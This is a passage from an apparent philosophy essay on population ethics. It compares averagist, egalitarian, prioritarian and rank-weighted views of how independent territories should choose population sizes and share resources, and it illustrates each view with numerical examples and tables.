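Averagists don't have this problem. When the number of people is fixed, they rank outcomes exactly as total utilitarians do and can ignore B. Egalitarians have to consider B even then, because a gain counts for more or less depending on how many people are better and worse off than the person who receives it. Much the same is true of rank-weighted views.

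### Matching the neighbours

The average and total versions differ when the parties also choose how many people there will be. On the example menu, the average version recommends the same uses of A as plain averagism for every a below 1/2. The total version is more surprising, and the next table gives its value, in billions, for every pair of choices when a = 0.25.

| | B: many | B: middling | B: few |
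|---|---|---|---|
| **A: many** | 2000 | 1669 | 1055 |
| **A: middling** | 1669 | 1800 | 966 |
| **A: few** | 1055 | 966 | 200 |

A total utilitarian in A always chooses *many*. A total egalitarian chooses *many* if B has chosen *many* or *few*, but *middling* if B has chosen *middling*. If B has chosen *middling*, choosing *many* would raise the world's total welfare from 1800 to 1900, but the inequality between the 100 billion people at 10 and the 30 billion at 30 would carry a penalty of 231. The weight a doesn't need to be large to change the choice, since anything above about 0.11 is enough.

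If egalitarians of this kind hold both territories, they may get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose both start with *middling*. If one party switches to *many* alone, the value of the world falls from 1800 to 1669, but if both switch, it rises to 2000. Even though each has the right values and knows exactly what the other is doing, neither can improve the world without an agreement to switch together.

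### Inequality within territories and between them

An egalitarian party with full control of A could at least make everyone there equally well off. How much inequality would remain in the world?

Some measures of inequality split neatly into a part within groups and a part between them. The best known is the index of the economist Henri Theil. Let m be the world's average welfare. Theil's index T is the average, over all people, of (w/m) · ln(w/m), where w is a person's welfare and ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when everyone is equally well off. If territory g has average welfare m(g), inequality T(g) among its own people, and a share s(g) of the world's total welfare, then

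T = Σ s(g) · T(g) + Σ s(g) · ln(m(g)/m)

The first sum measures inequality within territories. The second is what T would be if everyone in each territory lived at that territory's average, so it measures inequality between territories.

Suppose half of A's billion people live at 50 and half at 150, for an average of 100. Half of B's 100 billion people live at 5 and half at 15, for an average of 10. The table shows what happens when both territories remove their internal inequality, and when A then raises all its people to 200.

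| | Within territories | Between territories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both unequal inside | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.255 |
| Both perfectly equal inside | 0 | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| The same, with A's people at 200 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.327 |

Perfect equality within both territories removes about half of the world's inequality but none of the inequality between them. Once A's people reach 200, the world is more unequal by this measure than it was at the start, even though everyone within each territory is equally well off. Domestic policy can reduce the inequality between territories only by changing a territory's average.

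Theil's index depends only on ratios of welfare and works only when everyone's welfare is positive. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, gives a reason to doubt that ratios are the right measure. He compares a world where some people live at 2000 and others at 1000 with one where some live at 20 and others at 10. The first may be better overall, but he thinks it is hard to deny that its inequality is worse, with a gap of 1000 instead of 10. If the groups have the same relative sizes in both worlds, Theil's index gives both the same score, while the mean absolute difference is a hundred times higher in the first, which fits Temkin's judgement.

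In this example, the mean absolute difference also splits exactly into inequality within territories and inequality between them, because everyone in A is better off than everyone in B. (If some people in B were better off than some in A, part of the total would belong to neither.) Of the total of 6.67, inequality among B's people contributes 4.90, inequality among A's people less than 0.01, and the gap between the territories 1.76, the same as when the territories had no inequality within them.

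### Poorer territories, richer ones and new ones

An egalitarian in any territory wants to raise the poorer territories first. With A's people at 100, B's at 10 and a = 0.25, a unit of welfare for someone in B counts for about twice as much as a unit for someone in A. So an egalitarian would favour a transfer that took 50 billion units of welfare in total from A's people, as long as B's people gained a little more than 25 billion.

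Egalitarians want richer territories to show restraint, but if a is below 1/2, they don't want A's people to stay at 100 when the only alternative is 200 and nobody else could gain. They want A's owners to spend less on their own people when the same effort could do a bit more than half as much good in B. A's owners may well reply that they accepted a fixed share to avoid having to make that comparison.

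Egalitarians have a reason to favour new populations whose welfare is close to existing levels. Suppose 60 billion people live at 30, and a third territory, C, can support either 20 billion people at 30 or 5 billion at 130. The second option adds more welfare, 650 billion units against 600 billion. But on the total version with a = 0.25, it also adds an inequality penalty of 231 billion, so the first option is better. On the average version, the second option is still better, although the penalty cancels about half of the gain in average welfare.

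New people who are much worse off than everyone else are a harder case. If C could only support 20 billion people at welfare 5, a total utilitarian would welcome them. On the total egalitarian version, they add 100 billion units of welfare but also a penalty of 188 billion, so the world is better without them. The break-even welfare level is about 8.2. Below that, this version implies that C should stay empty even though its people would have lives worth living. Parfit, in a passage that Temkin quotes, asks why it is bad that such people are alive if they affect nobody else. Tarsney and Thomas say they can at least understand the view that adding good lives makes things worse if it increases inequality. An egalitarian in A would have to tell the owners of C, who may have no other use for the place, that their plan for a decent society is worse than leaving it empty.

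### Levelling down

Now suppose a disaster in A brings its billion people down from 100 to 10 and helps nobody. Everyone in the world now lives at 10, so the mean absolute difference is zero. Telic egalitarians must say this is in one way a change for the better. Many people find this implication absurd. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. Temkin imagines a world where half the people are blind. If equality is good in itself, blinding the sighted would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would not help the blind.

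Pluralists already say that causing the disaster would be wrong and that the disaster is bad overall, so neither claim answers the objection. With a = 0.25, the value of the world falls from 10.45 to 10, because the average falls by 0.89 and the penalty shrinks by only 0.44. People object to counting the 0.44 as an improvement at all.

Temkin accepts the implication and says it isn't absurd. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but that it would still be wrong to blind everybody: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other values would also have terrible implications if we pursued nothing else. Maximising welfare, for example, could require torturing an innocent person to give tiny benefits to enough other people.

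Temkin's main argument is that the objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which he thinks is false. According to the Slogan, one situation can't be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone in some respect. Suppose one generation uses up its resources and has children now, when it could have saved resources and had children a few years later. The parents are better off, and their children are no worse off than they would otherwise have been, because children born later would have been different people. Nobody is worse off, yet most of us think the wasteful policy is worse.

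Temkin also imagines an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints. Many people think this is worse than one in which the saints fare better, even if it is worse for nobody. The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that it is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers with a case that resembles a divided future. The saints live in one heaven and the sinners in an even better one, and the saints do not know that the sinners exist. He doubts that this makes the saints' own lives any worse, but thinks the arrangement is just as unjust.

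Parfit (2012) replies to this argument in *Another Defence of the Priority View* by pointing out that someone can reject the Slogan and still press the objection. We might think it good that wrongdoers get the punishment they deserve, or that people keep their promises, even when nobody benefits, and still be unable to believe that it is in any way better if everyone suffers misfortunes that leave them equally badly off. I make the same judgement about the disaster in A, and a story about saints does not change it.

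Temkin's cases show that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone, so the objection can't rest on the general principle that this is impossible. But they don't show that inequality can make an outcome worse in this way.

Parfit also rejects the defence that inequality is bad for the people who are worse off. He says that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it was not bad for people in Europe if people in America, unknown to them, were better off. He thinks the objection to egalitarianism has considerable force but is not decisive, and that seems right.

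### When levelling down is better overall

Parfit divides telic egalitarians into two groups. Moderates think that when greater inequality is worse for nobody, the benefits to the better off always outweigh the inequality. Strong egalitarians think the inequality can make the outcome worse overall. This difference matters to a party in a rich territory because only a strong egalitarian neighbor would, on balance, welcome its ruin.

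For the mean absolute difference, the line between them is exact. With the number of people fixed, levelling down the best-off group improves the world overall when

2a · (share of people who are worse off than that group) > 1

If the weight a is 1/2 or less, levelling down is good in one respect but never makes the world better overall. If a = 0.6, it makes the world better when the worse-off group includes more than about 83% of people. In the example that group includes 99%, so lowering the welfare of A's people from 100 to 10 raises the value of the world from 9.83 to 10. If A held a fifth of the world's people, levelling down would make the world worse at the same weight.

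Parfit argues that a moderate view is not trivial, as it would be if the benefits always outweighed the inequality. He points out that when inequality grows in a way that is worse for nobody, it can only grow a lot if the better off gain a lot, so the gains roughly keep pace with the loss of equality. Moderates can still object when someone loses. They might say, for example, that a world with half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than one with everyone at 100, although the better off gain more than three times what the worse off lose.

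The mean absolute difference can't produce that verdict when a is below 1/2. The unequal world scores 135 − 65a, which stays above 100 until a reaches about 0.54. At that weight, the view implies that levelling down is an improvement in worlds where the best-off group is small enough. A moderate who shares the judgement in Parfit's example therefore needs a different measure of inequality.

The choice of measure matters in the other direction too. Suppose the penalty for inequality is the standard deviation of welfare, another common measure, multiplied by a weight *a*. In a world of two groups, levelling down the better-off group improves things overall whenever *a* is greater than √(p/q), where p is that group's share of the population and q is everyone else's. For A, with one person in 101, the threshold is 0.1. If A held one person in ten thousand, it would be 0.01, so even neighbours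 who gave inequality very little weight would think the world better if A's people lost their advantage and nobody gained.

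## Priority for the worse off: by absolute level or by rank

Some people share the egalitarian's concern for the badly off but don't think inequality is bad in itself. They think a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off. "Worse off" can mean having low welfare or having lower welfare than other people. Parties who go by absolute welfare can compare uses of their own territory without considering what happens in anyone else's, but parties who go by rank usually can't.

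### Absolute priority

Prioritarianism, whose defenders include Parfit and the legal scholar Matthew Adler, gives priority by absolute level of welfare. Parfit argues that just as an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, an extra unit of welfare matters less, morally, the more welfare someone already has. The view is additive and sums f(w) over everyone, where w is a person's welfare and f always rises but more and more slowly. One example is f(w) = √w, which works as long as nobody has negative welfare. Raising someone from 10 to 20 then adds 1.31 to the value of the world, and raising someone from 100 to 110 adds 0.49, whoever else exists.

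On the example menu, *many* scores 316 billion, *middling* 164 billion and *few* 10 billion, so a prioritarian with this f chooses *many* in A whatever B has done. To choose between giving 10 more units to the half of A's people at 100 and giving 8 more to the half at 20, an egalitarian had to know whether B's people lived at 10 or at 50. A prioritarian counts the gain at 20 as 0.82 and the gain at 100 as 0.49, and so would have A's owners help the people at 20 in both cases.

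Prioritarians can still want one territory to do a lot for another. If people in A live at welfare level 100 and people in B at 10, a small gain counts about three times as much in B, so prioritarians would like A to use some of its resources to improve lives there. They care about people in other territories, but the value they give to a person's gain doesn't depend on how well off others are.

### Priority by rank

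The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rival view in *Relative Priority*. She ranks people from worst off to best off, multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks with each step up the ranking, and adds up the results. In her example the weights are 5, 3 and 1. If Bob is at 100, Ann at 200 and Cecil at 300, the score is 500 + 600 + 300 = 1400. If all three are at 200, the score is 1800.

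A prioritarian also prefers the equal outcome, so this case doesn't distinguish the views. Suppose that Ann and Bob live in A, at 100 and 200, and Cecil lives in B. A's owners can give Ann 10 more units or Bob 20 more. If Cecil is at 300, the rank-weighted view gives Ann a weight of 5 and Bob a weight of 3, so helping Bob is better, by 60 to 50. If Cecil is at 150, he ranks between them, so Bob's weight drops to 1 and helping Ann is better, by 50 to 20. A prioritarian with f(w) = √w helps Bob in both cases.

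Buchak compares a society to a chain. The strength of one link doesn't depend on the other links, but its importance to the chain's strength does. Similarly, she thinks Cecil's having more doesn't lower Ann's welfare, but gives it more weight in judging how well the society is doing. Inequality is not a separate bad thing added to the calculation.

Buchak also thinks priority by absolute level gives the wrong result when only one person exists. Suppose that person is Ann, and she would gain as much from going from 100 to 200 as from going from 200 to 300. A stranger who cares only about Ann should have equally strong reasons to help her with either, but the prioritarian formula gives the first gain more value. Rank weights avoid this because a person on her own always has the same rank. A prioritarian could apply f only when several people's interests are at stake. Buchak grants that this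 is possible but finds it less parsimonious.

### Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance

In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) derives the weights from choices behind the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's argument for averagism assumes that the chooser maximises her expected welfare. John Rawls thought she would look only at the worst position she might occupy. Buchak argues that a rational chooser may fall between the two.

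Buchak's example is someone deciding whether to leave a dull job, worth 4 for certain, for a start-up. The start-up guarantees at least 1, with an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 on top of that and a 1% chance of a further 1. Its expected value is 1 + 0.8 · 3 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.01 · 1 = 4.01, so someone who maximises expected value takes it. A cautious person might give proportionately less weight to benefits that arrive only if things go well, and square each probability. The start-up is then worth 1 + 0.64 · 3 + 0.09 · 2 + 0.0001 · 1, or about 3.1, so she keeps the dull job. Buchak thinks both people are rational.

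If people differ in their attitudes to risk, they may disagree behind the veil. Buchak settles this by asking how we should choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know. In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle agonising, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but Buchak thinks we should give him ice, because we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would.

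Her argument then has five premises:

1. People behind the veil agree on how good each position in society would be for its occupant.
2. They give themselves an equal chance of being anyone.
3. They weigh risks in the way just described.
4. We should attribute to them the most cautious reasonable attitude.
5. What they would choose tells us which distributions are better.

So the best-off tenth of a society should get the same weight that a very cautious person would give to the best tenth of her own possible futures.

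Buchak assumes the first two premises without argument, and Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the equal-chance premise is untenable. Another reply, *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020), applies Buchak's method to choices with uncertain results. In such cases, the method can recommend an option even though everyone concerned rationally prefers another, or even though the option is certain to produce a worse distribution.

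The step from one stranger to a whole society is also open to doubt. The man with the sore shoulder both runs the risk and stands to gain from it, whereas in a society some people lose so that others can gain. Buchak replies that in both cases we owe a justification to whoever ends up disappointed, and a stronger one to those who end up badly off. That seems a good reason to give the worse off extra weight, but it doesn't determine how much.

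The argument also takes the number of people as fixed, and Buchak leaves open how to extend the view when it isn't. One natural extension gives weights to proportions of the population, such as the best-off 1%. If A has a billion people at 100 and B has 100 billion at 10, the squared weights from the start-up case give the world a score of 10 + 90 · (1/101)², or about 10.01. This score equals the average minus half the mean absolute difference, so this version ranks worlds as an average egalitarian with a = 0.5 does.

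### Rank discounting when the population can change

The economists Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, give weights to positions in the line instead of proportions, so their view already covers populations of different sizes. Write x(r) for the welfare of the r-th worst-off person. Rank-discounted utilitarianism ranks populations by

V(X) = Σ βʳ · (u(x(r)) − u(c))

The sum runs from the worst-off person, r = 1, to the best off. The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1, u is an increasing function of welfare, and c is a critical-level parameter. The examples below take u(w) = w and c = 0, so V is the sum of βʳ · x(r).

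Suppose β is 0.8 and the only person in the world lives in A, at level 100. The world's score is 0.8 · 100 = 80. B's owners then create ten people at level 10, who take the first ten ranks and together contribute 35.7. The person in A moves to eleventh, so her weight falls from 0.8 to 0.8¹¹, or about 0.086, and she contributes 8.6. The world's score falls from 80 to 44.3, although she is as well off as before and the ten new people have good lives.

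The ten people would have improved the world if their welfare had been above 20. In general, new people who are worse off than everyone else improve the world only if their welfare is above V · (1 − β)/β, where V is the score without them. This critical level rises with the number of excellent lives. If ten people already live at 100, it is 89.3. With twenty it is 98.8, and with fifty it is 99.999. If the best-off person is above c, Asheim and Zuber's formula always puts the critical level between c and that person's welfare.

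So B's owners can't tell whether a plan for new people is good until they know how many people A has and how well off they are. The results can be as strange as the averagist's. If B had to choose between one person at −1 and ten people at 10, the formula would give the one person at −1 the higher score, 63.2 to 44.3.

Asheim and Zuber accept that adding good lives can make things worse, because they want to limit the effect of numbers. With β at 0.8, no number of people at 10 can score more than 40, so no such population is better than the one person at 100. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and what they call the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population of terrible lives there is a worse one of good lives. Critical-level utilitarianism implies one or the other, depending on the critical level. But the limit also applies to populations of very good lives. One person at 500 scores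 400, and no number of people at 100 reaches that.

Their other motive concerns sacrifices for later generations. Suppose all generations would be equally well off, but the present one could give something up to benefit every later one a little. Utilitarians say it should, however small the benefit, if there are enough later generations. Leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, never recommends this sacrifice, because the present generation would become the worst off. *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics* presents rank-discounting as a compromise between letting one worst-off person settle every comparison and letting a large enough number of better-off people settle it.

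Giving the most weight to the best off avoids the fall from 80 to 44.3. Theodore Sider described a view like this, called Geometrism, which Greaves discusses. If the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, starting with the best off, adding the ten people in B raises the score from 100 to 135.7. But if Jim is at 100 and Bob at 20, the score is 116, and making them equal by moving 40 units from Jim to Bob lowers it to 108. Sider offered the view only as a counterexample to a general claim, not as a serious proposal.

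### When rank-discounters can ignore their neighbours

Rank-discounters who own A can sometimes ignore B. If everyone in B is worse off than anyone A might contain, B's people come first in the order from worst off to best off, whatever A's owners do. This reduces the score of each of A's options by the same factor, so A's owners rank those options as they would if B were empty. If everyone in B is better off than anyone A might contain, A's owners can also ignore B, but only while the number of people in A stays the same. If that number can change, or if some people in B fall between A's people in the order, B can affect which option A's owners choose.

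With a discount factor of 0.8 per person, the twenty worst-off people in the world would get about 99% of the total weight. For the example menu, the next table therefore applies the discount once per billion people, and it shows the best choice in A.

| Discount factor per billion people | If B chose many | If B chose middling | If B chose few |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | many | many | many |
| 0.998 | many | middling | many |
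| 0.98 | middling | middling | middling |
| 0.8 | middling | middling | few |

With a factor of 0.999, the rank-discounter chooses as a total utilitarian does, and with 0.98, *middling* is always best. In the other two rows, A's plan depends on B. The factors in the top two rows differ by only about one part in a trillion per person, and it is hard to see how two rank-discounting parties could determine which is right.

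### Weights with a floor, and leximin

Geometric weights shrink towards zero, but Tarsney and Thomas also discuss weights that shrink towards a positive floor, so that nobody's welfare becomes negligible. For example, the r-th worst-off person could have a weight of 0.2 + 0.8ʳ. One person at 100, as in A, then gives a score of 100. Adding ten people at 10, as in B, lowers the score to 84.3, but adding twenty raises it to 100.5, and each further person at 10 adds about 2. In a large enough world, adding people counts roughly as it does for a total utilitarian, provided the new people are not worse off than everyone already there.

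Leximin compares the worst-off person in each of two worlds, then the second worst off if there is a tie, and so on. Asheim and Zuber show that their view approaches leximin as β approaches 0, and critical-level utilitarianism as β approaches 1. Leximin needs an extra rule to compare worlds with different numbers of people, and there are two main candidates.

Before comparing two worlds, Charles Blackorby and colleagues add imaginary people at a fixed critical level to the smaller one until the two populations are equal. This version is separable, so if the critical level is 20, it favours *middling* in A whatever happens in B, because *middling* has the most people above 20. But a party who holds this view will always prefer slightly more people barely above the critical level to fewer people with excellent lives.

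Arrhenius's version compares the two lines place by place until the shorter one runs out, and it favours *few* in A whatever B does. It ranks one person at 101 above any number of people at 100, which Asheim and Zuber think is enough to disqualify it. It also implies that adding anyone worse off than the best-off person in the world makes things worse, so one excellent life in A is a reason to leave B empty.

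These views also differ on how much a rich territory should give up to help a poor one. Suppose one person lives in A at 100, and everyone in B lives at 10. A programme would raise each person in B to 11 but make the person in A worse off. The table shows the most she could lose, on each view, before the programme made the world worse.

| View | Ten people in B | Thirty people in B |
|---|---|---|
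| Total utilitarianism | 10 | 30 |
| Rank weights with a floor of 0.2 | 19 | 50 |
| Prioritarianism with f(w) = √w | 28 | 71 |
| Geometric rank weights, β = 0.8 | 42 | 94 |
| Leximin | 90 | 90 |

Leximin lets A's person fall to 10 but no lower, because below 10 she would be worse off than anyone was before. Geometric weights can let her fall to about 6 when thirty people gain. Prioritarianism falls between these two, so a separable view can require a larger loss than some rank-weighted views do.

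On all of the rank-weighted views, the owners of a poor territory should help their worst off first. The views differ on how much a rich territory's own projects are worth. Suppose A's person could go from 100 to 200 without making anyone else worse off. With geometric weights, this adds 8.6 to the score when there are ten people in B, but only 0.1 when there are thirty. With the floor, it adds 28.6 when there are ten and 20.1 when there are thirty. Under leximin it is an improvement, but any gain to someone worse off, however small, would take priority.

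### The Snobbish Conclusion

Tarsney and Thomas's main objection to geometric weights is what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. These weights imply that, in some worlds with many excellent lives, adding one person just below the best-off level makes things so much worse that no number of additional people above that level could make up for it.

Suppose fifty people live in A at 100, and β is 0.8. If C's owners create one person at 99, she ranks first and everyone in A moves down one rank. The world's score falls by 0.80. Any better-off people they add later will rank after everyone in A, where the weights are tiny. Even infinitely many people at 17,000 would add only 0.78, so the world would still be worse than if C had stayed empty.

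Tarsney and Thomas write, "This seems crazy to us". They could just about understand the conclusion if it came from the view that creating people is always bad, but it doesn't, because a rank-discounter would welcome the same person at 99 if A's fifty people lived at 98. It doesn't come from a concern about average welfare or inequality either. Adding her makes the world worse only because it already contains enough slightly better lives.

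A rank-discounter could reply that 0.8 is too severe and that β should be very close to 1. This weakens the effect in any given world, but for every β below 1 the effect returns once there are enough excellent lives. Asheim and Zuber prove something similar: if we copy two populations enough times, their view ranks the copies as Arrhenius's version of leximin does, whatever β is. People who settle galaxies would be deciding how large the world's population is, so no β chosen in advance is safe. If the weights had a positive minimum, extra lives would never lose their value in this way, and enough people at 17,000 would make up for the one at 99.

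### Pressure without levelling down

Rank-weighted views avoid the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If one person's welfare falls and nobody else's changes, the person at each rank is at the same level as before or lower. Since all the weights are positive, the score can't rise. When the person in A falls from 100 to 10 while ten people live in B at 10, the score falls from 44.3 to 36.6. The loss counts for little, but it doesn't make the outcome better in any respect.

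An egalitarian might answer that the difference is only in how the formula is written. The squared weights gave the same ranking as the average minus half the mean absolute difference, and in the second formula a disaster in A shrinks the penalty. Buchak agrees that either formula can give the same ranking, but she thinks the reasons matter too. People who object to levelling down object to the claim that it is in one way good, and someone who merely gives less weight to the better off never makes that claim. That seems right, but it doesn't answer anyone who objects to the ranking itself.

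The reply also does little for the other parties to a settlement. Rank-discounters in B never want A's person to lose welfare unless someone else gains, but they may want her to give up 42 units so that ten people can gain one each. If she is a rank-discounter too, she will agree, and she will also think it would have been better if the ten had never existed.

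## Whether the comparison should cross borders at all

We usually measure averages, inequality and rank within one society, so someone could reply that the demands described so far come from applying reasonable formulas too widely. If each territory is its own society, and averagists, egalitarians and rank-weighters compare only people who share a society, A's owners can make their plans without considering B. Anyone who replies this way needs a reason to stop at the border. People who object to inequality for reasons that apply only between those who deal with one another have such a reason. For others, the border would be an exception to their own principles, and moving it could change their verdicts.

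### The Divided World

Parfit imagines a world in two halves, neither of which knows that the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one possible state of this Divided World, half of the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. The first state has the higher average, 150 against 140, but some of us may think it is worse overall.

People who think the inequality makes the first state worse can't point to the usual harms of inequality, since neither half can envy or dominate people it doesn't know about. They must think inequality is bad in itself, which is the telic view. The mean absolute difference in the first state is 50, so a two-factor egalitarian who gives inequality a weight of a values that state at 150 − 50a. She prefers the second state if a is above 0.2.

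Parfit points out that special concern for the worse off could also explain a preference for the second state. Whether it does depends on how strong that concern is. A prioritarian with f(w) = √w prefers the first state, where f(w) averages 12.07, compared with 11.83 in the second. One with f(w) = −1/w, which flattens much faster as w rises, prefers the second. So a preference for everyone at 140 doesn't prove that someone cares about equality across the ocean.

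The telic view naturally covers everyone who ever lives, so Parfit accepts that it implies it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. A telic egalitarian who wanted to leave neighbouring countries out of the comparison might answer that inequality is bad in itself only between groups that have some connection. Parfit thinks this answer is coherent but implausible, because it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were bad in itself in exactly the cases where it can also have its usual bad effects. If she limits her concern to a single community, he suspects that she really objects to social injustice.

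Awkwardly, the restriction also gives her a reason to keep groups apart. Suppose she gives inequality a weight of 0.25 and counts it only between groups in contact. The first state is worth 150 before any ship crosses the ocean and 137.5 once one arrives, even if nobody's welfare has changed. She would therefore have a reason to stop the ship. In a divided future she would have a reason to support Nardo's firewalls, since they would keep the inequality between territories from counting.

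Telic egalitarians do better to accept that distance makes no difference. The inequality between A's people at 100 and B's people at 10 is equally bad whether the territories trade every day or have never exchanged a signal.

### Objecting to how an inequality came about

Deontic egalitarians object to how someone produced an inequality, and they don't think the inequality is bad in itself. Parfit quotes John Rawls's remark that if a situation is unalterable, the question of justice does not arise. Nobody produced or maintained the inequality in the Divided World, so on this view it isn't unjust. Deontic egalitarians also avoid the Levelling Down Objection, because they can hold that we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so helps the worse off.

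Egalitarian views differ on what they require between territories that have no dealings with each other. On some views, people who produce goods together should share them equally, and nobody else has a claim. Broader versions cover all the goods in a community but still leave out outsiders, however badly off they are. Parfit notes that such egalitarians may favour less redistribution across the world than utilitarians do. If A's people could give up one unit of welfare to provide two in B, a utilitarian would want them to do it, but this kind of egalitarian might not mind if they refused.

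Dividing resources is another matter, because the parties to a settlement do it deliberately. Parfit imagines that we have agreed to share some resources equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally among us. Some deontic egalitarians think we then have no reason to redistribute, since nature hasn't treated anyone unfairly. Parfit mentions the philosopher David Gauthier, who thinks that a distributor of natural assets should probably give equal shares but doesn't object when nature distributes them unequally. Unsettled galaxies are like the manna that falls from the sky in Parfit's example, because nobody has earned them. But once the parties meet to divide them, the parties are distributors, and an equal division is the natural starting point.

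People may want an equal division to avoid favouritism, or because they think equal shares are the right outcome. Suppose A and B draw lots for two galaxies that look equally rich, and B's turns out to have half as much usable energy as A's. They have a reason to correct the result if they thought equal shares were the right outcome, but not if they only wanted to avoid favouritism, because nobody cheated. A settlement meant to be final therefore better suits egalitarians who only want to avoid favouritism.

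Equal shares could go to each person or to each party. If A and B each receive one unit of resources, A chooses *few* and B chooses *many*, then each person in A has a hundred times the resources of each person in B. Equal shares per person would give B 100 of every 101 units. But the parties can't calculate such shares in advance, because population sizes depend on what they do with the resources, and a party could gain resources by choosing *many*. Equal shares per party avoid both problems. B's people might complain that they have little, but their complaint would be against B's founders, who chose to have 100 billion people. That seems a fair answer if the founders received a fair share.

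Equal shares are also only a default, and the parties can depart from them for a good reason. A deontic egalitarian could accept Forethought's Milky Way split if the majority really has no use for the other galaxies and agreed to the split without pressure.

### Equality as a relationship

Relational egalitarians think equality is about how people relate to one another. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, contrasts this view with distributive theories, which regard two people as equal if they have equal amounts of some good, such as income or welfare. On her theory, two people are equal when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles the other can accept, and when they take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other. The aim is to end oppression, such as domination, exploitation and exclusion. People who don't know of each other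 can't oppress each other, so she would not object to the gap between 100 and 200 in the Divided World as an inequality.

Relational egalitarians would still ask some things of a territory they have no dealings with. Anderson thinks we have humanitarian obligations to everyone, such as relieving famine and disease. She also thinks that only just punishment or defence against violence could justify dominating or exploiting people, so a caste system in B would be unjust even if nobody in A had heard of it. A's relational egalitarians would want B to abolish its castes, but learning about them would not change how they should organise their own society.

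Trade would change what the territories owe each other. Anderson argues that people who take part in one economy produce its goods jointly, so they must be able to justify its rules to one another. Some egalitarians say that miners and firefighters injured at work chose the risk and have no claim to compensation. She replies that the people who use the metal and rely on the protection commissioned the work, and can't disclaim responsibility for the injuries. She adds in a note that the same reasoning applies across national borders as the economy becomes global. If A bought its metal from B's mines, A's buyers would owe B's miners more than humanitarian aid. Anderson concedes that her opponents would have a point about isolated, self-sufficient families, and two territories that never trade are in much the same position.

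Enforcing a border can itself be a way of dealing with the people outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) describes an argument that global egalitarians make against limiting equality to one state: states use force to keep outsiders away from better prospects, and so owe them a justification. This argument would apply if A's guards turned away people from B, but not if A and B were in separate galaxies and nobody could travel between them.

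Anderson sees no reason to think that her kind of equality requires equal resources at the start. People need secure, lifelong access to enough resources to avoid oppression and to function as equals in their society. An unequal division could therefore be acceptable if it left nobody at another party's mercy. Samuel Scheffler, another relational egalitarian, might ask for more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he is among those who model equality on relationships such as friendship and marriage, in which both people have equal power to shape the relationship and their interests count equally in joint decisions. By that standard, a division that the strongest party imposed would be objectionable even if the shares were equal.

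Most of the people who will live in the territories don't exist yet, so they can't take part in the division. The encyclopedia suggests that relational equality between generations could include a duty not to exploit future people's inability to influence decisions made now. Founders who set aside a poor territory for other people's descendants would violate this duty, even if no trade or travel ever connected the territories.

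Relational egalitarians disagree about whether equal relationships are valuable only because they are good for people. If these relationships were good in themselves and we should create more of them, isolation would be a loss, and we would have a reason to connect the territories. But if relational equality is a constraint on how we treat people, as several of its defenders think, two territories whose people never meet already satisfy it.

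The relational view itself limits the comparison to people who deal with one another, and the limit wasn't added to make a settlement easier. But a relational egalitarian still needs another view to choose between *many* and *few*, because a view about how people should treat one another doesn't determine how many people there should be.

### Averages within each territory

An averagist could try a similar limit by comparing only the average welfare within each territory. On one version, A's owners care only about A's average, so they choose *few* whatever B does, because it gives an average of 100. But they also have no reason to mind if B fills its territory with miserable people. An objection that Tarsney and Thomas raise against another restriction also applies here. It is hard to explain why making one part of the world better should count in an action's favour if it makes the whole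 world worse.

An impartial averagist would count every territory. She could work out the average in each territory and then take the mean of these averages. Her best choice in A is still *few*, whatever B does, and she also cares how B's people live. The trouble is that her ranking now depends on where the borders are:

| | A and B separate: mean of the two averages | A and B merged: one average |
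|---|---|---|
| A chooses few, B chooses many | 55 | 10.9 |
| Both choose middling | 30 | 30 |

The first row is better if the territories are separate, and the second is better if they merge, even though every person in each row has the same life either way. An averagist who preferred *few* in A before a merger would have to prefer *middling* afterwards, only because the law changed.

She could also improve the world by redrawing the map. Suppose territory A has a billion people at 100 and 20 billion at 20, and territory B has 100 billion at 10. The averages are 23.8 and 10. If the region where the 20 billion live becomes part of B, the average in A rises to 100 and the average in B rises to 11.7. The mean of the two averages rises from 16.9 to 55.8, but nobody is better off. The average across all 121 billion people stays at 12.4.

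Adding up the territories' averages, instead of taking their mean, creates another problem. If a territory of 30 billion people with an average of 30 splits into two identical halves, its contribution doubles from 30 to 60. Grill's proposal to add up the averages of successive generations has a similar weakness, since someone has to decide where one generation ends and the next begins.

Different weights for the territories would not solve this. Suppose two territories have n₁ and n₂ people, with averages c₁ and c₂. After a merger the average is (n₁c₁ + n₂c₂)/(n₁ + n₂), which weights each old average by its territory's population. If the merger is to make no difference for any c₁ and c₂, the weights before it must also be proportional to population. But the population-weighted average of the territories' averages is the average for the whole world, so the averagist's best choice in A again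 depends on B.

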